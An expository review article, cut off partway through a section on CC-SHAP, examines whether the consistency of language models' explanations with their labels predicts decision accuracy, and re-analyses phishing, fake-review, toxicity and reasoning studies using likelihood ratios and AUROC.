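# Explanation consistency and decision accuracy in language models

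## What explanation consistency and accuracy each measure

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any passage it is given. Many people now use these models as classifiers, for instance to sort emails into phishing and legitimate, or film reviews into positive and negative. The same model can also write out reasons for the label it produced. Explanation consistency is the agreement between those reasons and that label, while accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Consistency can suggest accuracy in a person, because someone whose reasons fit their answer has often thought the matter through. Whether it does so in language models is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because researchers measure at least four different things under the name of consistency.

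In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) gave three fairly small models the same phishing email, a fake Chase Bank customer survey. Llama 7B labelled it legitimate, explaining that the subject line announced a survey from the bank, the sender's name matched the company, and the link led to a secure website. Llama 8B and Wizard 7B labelled it phishing, and both explanations mentioned a sender's address outside Chase's domain and wording that pressed the customer to hurry.

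Accuracy compares the model's prediction with the truth. Llama 7B labelled this email legitimate, but it was phishing, so the prediction was wrong. Consistency compares the stated reasons with the prediction. Here the reasons fitted the prediction, and a busy customer might well accept them. Faithfulness compares the stated reasons with the process inside the model, the arithmetic that turned the words of the email into a label. Nobody can simply read that process off the explanation.

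### Four kinds of consistency

An explanation has label support if a reader who accepted it would arrive at the model's label. Llama 7B's explanation supports its label, since a familiar sender and a secure link do suggest a legitimate email. Ye and Durrett (2022) call this property "consistency" in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* and give an example that lacks it. Asked which of two men was older, the OpenAI model InstructGPT gave 1835 as George Atzerodt's birth year and 1808 as Andrew Johnson's, then answered Atzerodt, even though those years make Johnson older.

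Attribution agreement is the degree to which the input words that pushed the model towards its label, such as "bank" and "security", also shaped its explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested a version of this in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. Kuikel and colleagues measured it with a score called CC-SHAP, on which 1 is perfect agreement. For the fake survey, Llama 7B scored 0.991 but chose the wrong label, while Wizard 7B scored 0.285 and chose the right one.

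Explanation stability measures whether the same reasons recur across repeated runs. If Llama 7B processes the survey email ten times and the subject line and the secure link appear as reasons every time, the explanation is stable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations from one run to the next, so a single explanation may be one of many the model could produce.

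Reason dependence is whether a model's prediction changes when the reason cited in its explanation is removed. If the explanation for an email's label cites the subject line, a tester can delete that line and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the prediction did not depend on the subject line, or at least not on it alone.

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might support the label and be the same on every run, even though the label depends on a word the explanation never mentions.

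### Faithful, plausible and factual explanations

This literature often uses two older terms, plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* should be kept strictly apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would take the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

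Ye and Durrett count an explanation as factual when the input text supports it. Their example of a non-factual explanation gave the number 64 for a manga series where the text had 24. It is doubtful whether Llama 7B's explanation meets this standard, because the text of an email cannot establish that its link is secure.

None of these properties makes a prediction correct. If Llama 7B did rely on the sender's name, as its explanation claimed, the explanation is faithful even though the email is phishing. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the true labels at all, because a good method has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

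They also invented an opposite case, in which a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights are unfaithful because they have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Yet they would help users find errors, because the explanations look better when the output is correct. So faithfulness doesn't guarantee that an explanation helps users find errors, or vice versa.

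The four kinds of consistency are often proposed as tests of faithfulness. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the parts of a model that produce the answer may differ from the parts that produce the explanation. Explanations can still help predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model studied improved other models' predictions of the explaining model's behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. That behaviour includes mistakes, so the gains do not show that the model's answers were correct.

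### Label first or explanation first

The model writes its label before its reasons in predict-then-explain, and after them in explain-then-predict. The order matters because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. Ye and Durrett had their models pick the most likely next word every time, so an explanation could change the label only if it came first.

Asking for the explanation before the label lowered one model's accuracy and raised another's. Both were tested on E-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. InstructGPT's accuracy was 59.4% with the label first and 41.8% with the explanation first. For text-davinci-002, a stronger OpenAI model, the figures were 69.4% and 75.6%. Newer models have long overtaken both, but the results still show that asking for an explanation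 first can change the prediction it is meant to explain.

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, took explain-then-predict further and built a system whose second half saw only the explanation, never the original sentences. Label accuracy slipped from 83.96% in a predict-then-explain network to 81.71%. Among the correctly labelled cases in a hand-checked sample of 100, however, the share of sound explanations rose from 34.68% to 64.27%. (The comparison is not quite clean. Camburu chose the settings of the first network for label accuracy and those of the second for the quality of its explanations, and added an attention mechanism to the second.)

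In such a design, the model predicts the label from the explanation alone, so label support is partly built in. This lowers accuracy when explanations leave out needed information. On one set of commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a model given only the human-written explanation chose the right answer 68.63% of the time, compared with 80.84% for a model that also had the question. A chat model that reasons before it answers can still read the email when it writes the label, so the label doesn't have to follow from the reasons.

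### A formal definition, and what it leaves out

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give consistency an exact form: inputs that receive the same explanation should receive the same prediction. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to input x, and e(x) for the explanation. The consistency at x is then

m(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ),

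where x′ is a random input of the sort that the model meets in practice. Averaging m(x) over all inputs gives a figure for the whole system. In their example a model sorts landscape photographs by habitat and labels one of them "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". If every other picture with that explanation also gets "savannah", the consistency at that picture is 1. If a quarter of them get "rainforest", it is 0.75. Of the four kinds above this comes closest to label support, because it measures how well one could recover the label from the explanation. It needs no human reader, though, and the explanation could just as well be a code word.

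The formula doesn't use the true label, so accuracy can't be proved from consistency in this sense alone. Suppose a phishing filter labels about 90% of emails correctly, and every label is then reversed while the explanations stay the same. Any two emails that shared a label before still share one, so m(x) is unchanged for every email, but accuracy falls to about 10%. Any link between consistency and accuracy must therefore come from facts about particular models and tasks, which researchers can only find by checking against true labels. For example, *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared explanations with outside evidence about which words count for or against a label, and found systematic differences between the explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

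The definition is also hard to apply to free text, because it compares cases that share an explanation, and free-text explanations can all be unique. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in the worst case no finite sample can distinguish a system with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5. In one of their experiments, the "explanation" of a film review's label was all the words of the review. Its consistency is 1 by the definition, but their estimator returned 0 because no two reviews were alike.

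Grouping similar explanations helps, but the result then depends on the grouping. For one type of numerical explanation, which has perfect consistency in theory, estimates of consistency on a dataset about incomes ranged from 0.11 to 0.95 depending on how the numbers were coarsened. Two emails will almost never receive the same explanation word for word, so work on language models mostly uses other measures, and each of the four kinds has its own.

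### What it takes to predict accuracy

Suppose that some check sorts explanations into consistent and inconsistent. The check predicts accuracy if

P(correct | consistent) > P(correct | inconsistent).

Bayes' rule shows what this requires. It gives one equation for correct predictions and another for wrong ones:

P(correct | consistent) = P(consistent | correct) × P(correct) / P(consistent)

P(wrong | consistent) = P(consistent | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(consistent)

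Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(consistent) and leaves a statement about odds:

odds of correct after the check = odds of correct before × P(consistent | correct) / P(consistent | wrong).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Doctors use the same formula for medical tests. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of an 80-year-old man who has an 80% chance of prostate cancer before a blood test, or odds of 4 to 1. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.3, so the odds rise to 41.2 to 1 and the probability to 98%.

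A check on explanations predicts accuracy if and only if correct predictions pass it more often than wrong ones, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1. A high pass rate among correct predictions is not enough. Suppose 90% of correct predictions pass and 60% of wrong ones do, for a ratio of 1.5. If the model is right half the time, a pass raises the chance that a label is correct from 50% to 60%. If the model is right 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 93%, and a label that fails the check is still right 69% of the time. The ratio is useful because, in theory, it does not depend on how often the model is right. Habibzadeh notes that in medicine this independence holds only roughly. A ratio measured on easy emails may well not hold for hard ones.

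A check that nearly every explanation passes can tell little about correctness. The correct predictions that pass cannot outnumber the correct predictions, so

P(correct | consistent) ≤ P(correct) / P(consistent).

Ye and Durrett's results on E-SNLI show how tight this limit can be. InstructGPT labelled 62.0% of 250 examples correctly, and 98.8% of its explanations supported the label, so only about three failed the check. Even if all of those had come with wrong labels, only 62.8% of the labels that passed would have been correct. The result of the check matched the correctness of the label in 62.0% of cases, no better than assuming that the model was always right. The few failures might still have been worth examining.

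Many measures give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and for these the usual yardstick is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* puts it for question answering, AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one. A perfect score reaches 1, and a coin toss 0.5. Ties count as half, so for a pass-or-fail check the formula reduces to

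AUROC = ½ + ½ × [ P(consistent | correct) − P(consistent | wrong) ].

On the E-SNLI figures, this cannot exceed 0.52. Scores that hardly vary have the same weakness. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of wrist X-rays, and its average confidence was 90.0 for both correct and incorrect readings.

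AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can be high when accuracy is low. *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence* describes a model that extracted lymph node status with an accuracy of only 0.61, but whose confidence scores flagged the errors with an AUROC of 0.93. For the number of metastatic nodes, the accuracy was 0.92 and the AUROC 0.66. A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones without using any explanation. In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, the average log-probability of the words in an answer did so with an AUROC of 0.734. That result is a baseline for any check on explanations, since the model already computes these probabilities when it generates the answer.

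### Comparing models and comparing decisions

The claim that more consistent explanations go with more accurate predictions can mean that models with higher consistency scores make fewer mistakes, which matters to somebody choosing which model to buy. It can also mean that, within a single model, the predictions with higher consistency scores are more often right. Somebody who already has a model needs to know this to decide which of its labels to act on and which to pass to a person (selective prediction).

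The phishing study shows how far apart the two can be. Kuikel and colleagues ran their three models on 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones, with these results:

| Model | Mean CC-SHAP, phishing | Correct labels, phishing | Mean CC-SHAP, legitimate | Correct labels, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.966 | 40% | 0.978 | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 0.955 | 30% | 0.974 | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.123 | 80% | 0.192 | 95% |

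When the models are compared on the phishing emails, high attribution agreement looks like a bad sign, because the two Llama models have very high scores but miss most of the attacks. Kuikel and colleagues reasonably conclude that a high score does not always go with accurate decisions. But all three models have a higher average score on the legitimate emails than on the phishing emails, and they also label the legitimate emails more accurately, so within each model the higher score goes with higher accuracy.

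I would not conclude much from either pattern. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many ways besides their scores. Within each model, the gap between the two averages is smaller than the spread of scores among the phishing emails. The Llama models also labelled most emails legitimate, whether or not they were, which by itself guarantees a good result on the legitimate half. The averages also don't show whether the eight phishing emails Llama 7B caught had higher scores than the twelve it missed, which is what a user of that model would want to know.

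## Whether the explanation supports the label

Label support requires the explanation to lead a reader to the model's label. This is probably what most people mean when they say that an answer and its reasons agree, but it is a weak standard because the reasons don't have to be true.

Logicians distinguish a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. If an explanation is true and logically implies the label, the label must be correct. So when a wrong label comes with a supporting explanation, either the explanation contains something false or it makes the label likely without guaranteeing it.

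### How to judge label support

People can judge whether an explanation supports a label by reading it, and they apparently agree on this more easily than on whether the reasoning is coherent. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning that models had written before answering multiple-choice questions and removed the final answer. Annotators then chose the option that the remaining text supported, or "inconclusive". Two annotators made the same choice 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When annotators judged whether the reasoning was logically coherent, kappa was only 0.39.

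If explanations have a predictable form, fixed rules can check them in place of a reader. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model made predictions on 20 small datasets, each with two input numbers, and stated the rule it had used. The researchers drew the boundary that the stated rule implied. Both the rule and the predictions matched the data in six datasets, and neither did in ten. In the other four, the predictions were mostly right but the rule implied a different boundary, so applying the rule would have given less accurate predictions than the model's own.

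For free text, most researchers now use an entailment model to decide whether the label (the hypothesis) follows from the explanation (the premise). A general-purpose language model can also do this fairly well when the question is simple. In *AutoRubric* (2025), a manual check of 100 cases found that such a judge detected over 85% of the mismatches between reasoning and answer, and that over 90% of the mismatches it flagged were real. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues gave the same outputs to three judge models, and all three agreed in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

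However, researchers give their judges different criteria. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning as inconsistent if it reaches a different answer or no clear answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) accepts a change of position, but only if the later text points out what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. Inconsistency rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

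Researchers can also skip the judge and measure how far the explanation shifts the model's own probabilities towards the label.

### Ye and Durrett's experiment

Ye and Durrett studied OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, which are now obsolete. Their experiment is still useful because, for the same predictions, they judged separately whether the explanation supported the label and whether it was factual, and reported how closely each was related to accuracy.

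Ye and Durrett used three datasets with 250 test examples each. The first, E-SNLI, is the set of sentence pairs described earlier. The second, AdvHotpot, has questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs mixed in. They chose its examples so that GPT-3 got half of them right when it answered without explanations. They made up the third, SYNTH. Each SYNTH example contains four pairs of sentences such as "Tiffany calls Nicholas" and "Nicholas is a musician". The four pairs cover every combination of two verbs and two professions, so no shortcut leads to the answer.

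Asking for explanations did not reliably make the models more accurate. On SYNTH, text-davinci-002 rose from 72.0% to 86.9% when it wrote the explanation first, but OPT fell from 40.5% to 29.6%.

Ye and Durrett then assessed all four models' explanations on SYNTH by rule. On the other two datasets, they read InstructGPT's explanations themselves. Their kappa for factuality was 0.85 on 100 AdvHotpot examples that more than one of them had annotated. They did not judge factuality on E-SNLI, because its explanations often depend on common knowledge that the two sentences neither state nor rule out.

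An explanation can be false and still support the label, as one of the SYNTH outputs shows. The question was who calls a governor. In the text, Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor, and Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician. The model answered Tiffany, "because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." Nicholas is not a governor, but anyone who accepted the explanation would also answer Tiffany.

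This was typical. When InstructGPT gave its label first on SYNTH, 95.2% of its explanations supported the label, but only 51.6% were factual.

### Rebuilding the counts

What matters for error-finding is how often the label was correct when the explanation supported it, and how often when it did not. Ye and Durrett's results table gives only totals, but the counts follow from them by a little arithmetic that is not in their paper. Let n be the number of examples, A the number of correct predictions, C the number of supporting explanations, and G the number of cases in which the two matched (a correct prediction with a supporting explanation, or a wrong one without). Then the number of correct predictions with supporting explanations is

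x = (A + C + G − n) / 2.

For InstructGPT on SYNTH with the label first, the published percentages correspond to A = 137, C = 238 and G = 143, so x = (137 + 238 + 143 − 250) / 2 = 134. The same calculation works for factuality. These are the shares of InstructGPT's predictions that were correct:

| Task and order | Explanation supports label | Does not support label | Explanation factual | Not factual |
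|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, label first | 134 of 238 (56%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 120 of 129 (93%) | 17 of 121 (14%) |
| SYNTH, explanation first | 115 of 162 (71%) | 31 of 88 (35%) | 122 of 182 (67%) | 24 of 68 (35%) |
| AdvHotpot, label first | 129 of 205 (63%) | 6 of 45 (13%) | 126 of 173 (73%) | 9 of 77 (12%) |
| AdvHotpot, explanation first | 152 of 228 (67%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 152 of 199 (76%) | 3 of 51 (6%) |

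(One published figure, for factuality on SYNTH with the explanation first, does not correspond to a whole number of examples, so those two counts are approximate. The table leaves out E-SNLI, whose figures do not yield whole numbers either.)

In every row, predictions with supporting explanations were more often correct than predictions without them. But on SYNTH with the label first, InstructGPT was right 56% of the time when the explanation supported the label, barely above its overall accuracy of 54.8%. Its explanations supported the label for 98% of correct predictions and 92% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. They were factual for 88% of correct predictions and 8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 11. For ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, label support had an AUROC of 0.53 and factuality had an AUROC of 0.90.

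When the explanation came first, this advantage of factuality on SYNTH disappeared, probably because the order affects which errors occur. If the label comes first, the model writes an explanation to fit it, so when the label is wrong, the explanation has to misstate the facts. If the explanation comes first, it can report true facts about the wrong people, and the label may then not follow from it. Label support is therefore a weaker test of predict-then-explain outputs.

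### Why a failure tells more than a pass

In the table, a non-supporting explanation lowered the chance of a correct label much more than a supporting one raised it. On SYNTH with the label first, the chance was 29.8 percentage points below average with a non-supporting explanation and 1.5 points above with a supporting one. On AdvHotpot with the explanation first, it was about 48 points below and 5 above.

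Much of this is simple arithmetic. The overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy among passes and the accuracy among failures, weighted by how many there are of each. It follows that

(rise among passes) × (number of passes) = (fall among failures) × (number of failures).

In the SYNTH example, accuracy was 1.5 points above the overall rate for the 238 predictions that passed and 29.8 points below it for the 12 that failed. Each shift times its group's size comes to about 357, so the smaller group has the larger shift. A pass is therefore weak evidence here, as on E-SNLI, though the few failures may be strong evidence. Factuality split the same predictions almost evenly, 129 to 121, and its two shifts were almost equal, at 38 points up and 41 down.

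The equation fixes only the ratio between the two shifts. It does not guarantee that failures are related to whether labels are correct, since both shifts would be zero if failures were equally common among right and wrong labels. Failures were not evenly distributed on these datasets, but some rows provide little evidence. With only 12 failures, 3 correct labels among them would be compatible with a true rate of correct labels anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

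When a model is more accurate, its label is also more likely to be correct even if the explanation doesn't support it. When text-davinci-002 wrote its explanation first on SYNTH, the label was correct in 195 of the 213 cases (92%) where the explanation supported it and 20 of the 37 cases (54%) where it didn't. The odds of a correct label were about 6 to 1 overall, and fell to about a fifth of that when the explanation didn't support the label. Rejecting every label with a non-supporting explanation would therefore have discarded 20 correct labels and 17 incorrect ones.

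### Rejecting and recalibrating answers

Ye and Durrett also used the explanations to improve the predictions. On SYNTH, a program can check factuality exactly, because each explanation consists of two statements that either appear in the text or don't. They went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and chose the first whose explanation was factual. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

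Real explanations rarely allow an exact check, so for the other datasets they used word overlap as a rough substitute. On E-SNLI, the score v is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the first of the two sentences. On AdvHotpot, they compared each sentence of the explanation with the paragraph that it overlapped most, and then took the lowest result, because a single invented sentence is enough to make an explanation false. A small calibrator combined this score with the model's original probabilities p:

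p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

Here W and b are a few numbers learned from extra labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into new probabilities that add up to 1. The calibrator can change the label if a different one now has the highest probability.

On E-SNLI with 128 labelled examples, the calibrator raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so most of the gain did not come from the explanations. With 32 labelled examples, the explanation score added nothing (64.2% against 64.4%). On AdvHotpot, Ye and Durrett used the calibrator to decide which questions the model should answer. They measured average accuracy as the model answered a growing share of the questions, starting with those on which it was most confident. The calibrator raised this average from 64.4 to 68.8 when the model gave the explanation first, and from 58.4 to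 62.6 when it gave the label first.

These methods all compare the explanation with the input, so none of them tests whether the explanation supports the label. Word overlap is also a crude comparison, because an explanation can reuse the words of a text and still get a number wrong, as in the manga example. Ye and Durrett call the overlap a weak signal and suggest that a strong entailment model could do better.

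### Measuring support from the model's own probabilities

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a good explanation must count against the opposite label. In their example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and then, when asked, why the same review is fake. It cites the large amount of positive language both times. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but the positive language doesn't support either label if it fits both equally well.

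Their measure is called PEX, for prediction-explanation consistency. Write q for the question, including the review, a for the predicted label and e for the explanation. PEX asks how much more likely the model is to write e in defence of a than in defence of the opposite label:

C(e) = log [ P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, not a) ].

By Bayes' rule this equals the change that the explanation makes to the log-odds of the label:

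C(e) = log [ P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e) ] − log [ P(a | q) / P(not a | q) ].

Zhao and Daumé used the second form because the probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on its length. They compared the probability of the label given the review alone with its probability when the prompt also included the explanation. They counted scores above 2 as consistent, following a convention from older work on the weight of evidence, and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

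Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama-2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B to detect fake reviews on TripAdvisor and Amazon. The classifiers performed well, with F1 scores of 94% and 93%. F1 combines the share of flagged reviews that are fake with the share of fake reviews that are flagged. Yet 61.7% of Yi's explanations scored below 0, as did 75.4% of Llama's and 85.6% of Mistral's.

This appears to be a striking case of accurate labels with bad explanations. It also shows that an inconsistent explanation can be very weak evidence that the label is wrong. If about 7% of the labels were wrong, roughly nine in ten of the inconsistent explanations would have accompanied a correct label, even if every wrong label had an inconsistent explanation.

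But PEX can give an explanation a negative score, and so mark it as inconsistent, even when the model still strongly favours the label after reading it. Suppose the model gives the label a probability of 0.99 after reading the review and 0.95 after reading both the review and the explanation. The odds fall from 99:1 to 19:1, so with natural logarithms the score is 2.94 − 4.60, or about −1.65. A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.60 gets a positive score, although it ends up far less sure of the label.

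An explanation also has little room to raise the label's probability when the model is already confident. To score 2, it must raise that probability from 0.50 to about 0.88, or from 0.99 to about 0.9986. Since the explanation mostly repeats points from a review the model has already read, there is no strong reason to expect such a rise. Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned the classifiers on reviews without explanations, so the unfamiliar prompt alone could have made them less certain. Some of the 62% to 86% may therefore result from how the score works rather than from explanations that argue for the wrong label.

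The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé computed them with three different prompts and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. The confidence intervals ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, depending on the model and the pair of prompts. They consider the rankings relatively robust. But at a correlation of 0.4, about three in ten pairs of explanations reverse order when the prompt changes, which is a lot for anyone who wants to judge a single decision.

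They then trained the models to write higher-scoring explanations. For each review they sampled 80 explanations, ranked them by PEX, and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred text in a pair over the other. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Zhao and Daumé also report the gains as 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that passes through zero. Mistral's average on the TripAdvisor reviews was still negative after training. Even the best of its sampled explanations had averaged −2.1, compared with 4.4 for Llama-2, so it had few good examples to learn from.

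The researchers also tested whether the new explanations were more faithful. They trained "student" models on 10 or 20 of a classifier's decisions, together with its explanations, and measured how well the students predicted its other decisions. The students' F1 scores were 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with the new explanations than with the old ones, which suggests that the new explanations were more informative about the classifier, including its mistakes. The training changed how the models explained a given label but didn't change which label they gave, so the consistency scores could rise without any change in accuracy.

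### When nearly every explanation passes

*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, to sort social media posts by type of toxicity and explain the result. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each explanation entailed the predicted label. One of the researchers independently judged 150 of the same cases and agreed closely with GPT-4o-mini, with a kappa of 0.92.

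Between 96.4% and 99.6% of the explanations entailed their labels. Classification was much worse, as shown by the macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes) of the models trained on 256 examples per class.

| Task | T5: explanations entailing the label | T5: macro-F1 | Llama: explanations entailing the label | Llama: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 99.2% | 0.62 | 97.5% | 0.64 |
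| Latent Hate | 98.8% | 0.65 | 97.3% | 0.69 |
| Implicit Hate | 99.6% | 0.59 | 98.1% | 0.60 |

T5 had the higher entailment rate and the lower classification score on all three tasks. The differences are small, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The entailment rates themselves are more informative than the differences between models. If a third of the labels on some task were wrong and 3.6% of the explanations failed the entailment check, at least 89% of the wrong labels would have come with an explanation that entailed them.

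One reason for such high rates is that an explanation can contain its own conclusion. In an example from Nghiem and colleagues, the explanation ends by calling the post "an example of implicit hate", and the label that follows is Implicit Hate. Any competent judge will find that the explanation entails the label, even if the reasons given are poor. Ovalle and colleagues avoided at least the most obvious form of this problem by removing the final answer before judging.

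The training method in *SMARTER* gives another reason to doubt that a model's explanation supports its label. For each training post, Nghiem and colleagues had the model write an explanation for the correct label and one for every incorrect label, and then trained it to prefer the correct version. The method depends on models writing an argument for a label they are given, even a wrong one. If a model can write a supporting explanation for any label, its explanation for the label it chose is poor evidence that the label is correct.

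### Tests that separate right answers from wrong ones

Ovalle and colleagues come closest to repeating Ye and Durrett's comparison on more recent models. They collected about 66,000 answers from six open models to questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. With the final answer removed, Llama-4-Scout judged which option the reasoning supported. They report how often the reasoning failed to support the answer, overall and among wrong answers. Together with each model's accuracy, that is enough to work out how often an answer was correct in either case. For the English questions, the results of this calculation are:

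| Model | Reasoning does not support answer | Correct when it does | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.6% | 88% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.8% | 90% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2% | 88% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B-thinking | 0.9% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.1% | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 88% | 44% |

As in 2022, failing the check is more informative than passing it. Llama-4-Scout's answers are correct 87% of the time overall, 88% when the reasoning supports the answer, and 46% when it does not. Answers that fail are therefore worth checking again, but failures are rare, and 89% of the model's wrong answers came with reasoning that supported them. When used to rank all the model's answers, the check has an AUROC of only about 0.55.

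In Korean, the same model's reasoning failed to support its answer much more often, in 12.6% of cases, but a failure was a weaker sign that the answer was wrong. The answer was correct 57% of the time after a failure and 84% otherwise. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the higher failure rate to weaker reasoning in languages with non-Latin scripts. Translation may also have contributed, because they translated all the reasoning into English before judging it, and a mistranslated word can break an argument that was sound in Korean.

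The judge is the weakest part of this study. Llama-4-Scout matched the human annotators on only 62.5% of the 24 examples where they agreed with each other. The sample is small, but if the judge's error rate is anywhere near 37.5% and the true inconsistency rate is 3%, its mistakes would far outnumber the real inconsistencies. The judge also saw the original question, as the human annotators did, so it may pick the option that fits the historical facts in its training data instead of the one the reasoning supports. Wrong answers would then look unsupported more often than they really were, and the check would seem better at finding errors than it is.

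*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with outside evidence on more than 100,000 film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries, all labelled by the model. A simple word-based classifier identified the words in each text that most strongly supported or contradicted a label. On the news articles, DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned 53% of the supporting words when its label was correct and 47% when it was wrong. They mentioned 15% of the contradicting words when the label was correct and 25% when it was wrong. The other two datasets showed the same pattern.

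This looks like good evidence that explanations differ between right and wrong predictions, but part of the gap may come from how words were counted. According to the detailed description of the method, a word counted as supporting or contradicting the label chosen by the simple classifier, which was not always DeepSeek-R1's label. If the classifier correctly chose "business" and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose "sports", an explanation that mentioned the sports words in the article would support DeepSeek-R1's label, but those words would count as contradicting. To that extent the measure records a disagreement between two classifiers, which can be a useful warning but doesn't show that the explanation failed to support its label.

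Models that answer questions about images sometimes give correct answers that their reasoning doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture and let the model continue. Several open models still answered many questions correctly, but the reasoning before the answer often stated the opposite. Among these models, those that best resisted the false statements were also the most inconsistent, even on questions without a false statement. Their answers apparently depended more on the image than on the written reasoning, which made them more accurate despite the false statements but less consistent. Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both more robust and more consistent, so robustness and consistency don't have to conflict.

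Cao and colleagues trained four open image models with rewards for correct answers, then had GPT-5 extract the conclusion of each model's reasoning and compare it with the final answer. Where the two disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. Someone who finds a mismatch should therefore not simply replace the answer with whatever the reasoning implied. Whether inconsistent answers are as reliable as consistent ones is a separate question, which this comparison doesn't settle. In one extreme case, a model with 2 billion parameters failed the check on every answer to a set of visual puzzles and still got 51% of them right, so the check could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning.

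Han and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models on seven kinds of task and found almost no relation between accuracy and their measure of faithfulness. After allowing for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). Their measure combines label support with a test of whether the model responds to flawed reasoning that the researchers insert. A model that follows the inserted flaw to a wrong answer can count as faithful, so the design itself weakens the link between faithfulness and accuracy. Without inserted reasoning, the models' answers seldom contradicted their earlier reasoning, so there were again too few failures to show much about accuracy.

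## Whether the label and the explanation depend on the same words

A model might label an email as phishing because of the word "survey" and then cite the sender's address as the reason. The address does suggest phishing, so the explanation supports the label and would pass the checks in the previous section. Measures of attribution agreement are designed to detect this mismatch by testing whether the same words in the email led the model to both the label and the explanation, regardless of the explanation's content.

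In an early test of this, Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked the input words by their influence on the explanation, hid the most influential ones and measured how often the model still chose the correct label. On all three of their datasets, this lowered accuracy more than the baseline did, though less than hiding the words that mattered most for the label. So the label and the explanation depended on at least some of the same words. But this result describes a whole dataset, and someone checking the explanation for a single input, such as an email, needs a score for that input. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP, which provides such a score.

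### How CC-SHAP works

CC-SHAP is built on Shapley values, which come from game theory. They divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each player adds. Here the players are the input words, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to its label. To see what a word adds, a program hides some of the words, records the label's probability, reveals the word and records the probability again. The gain can depend on which other words are visible, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible selection of the others:

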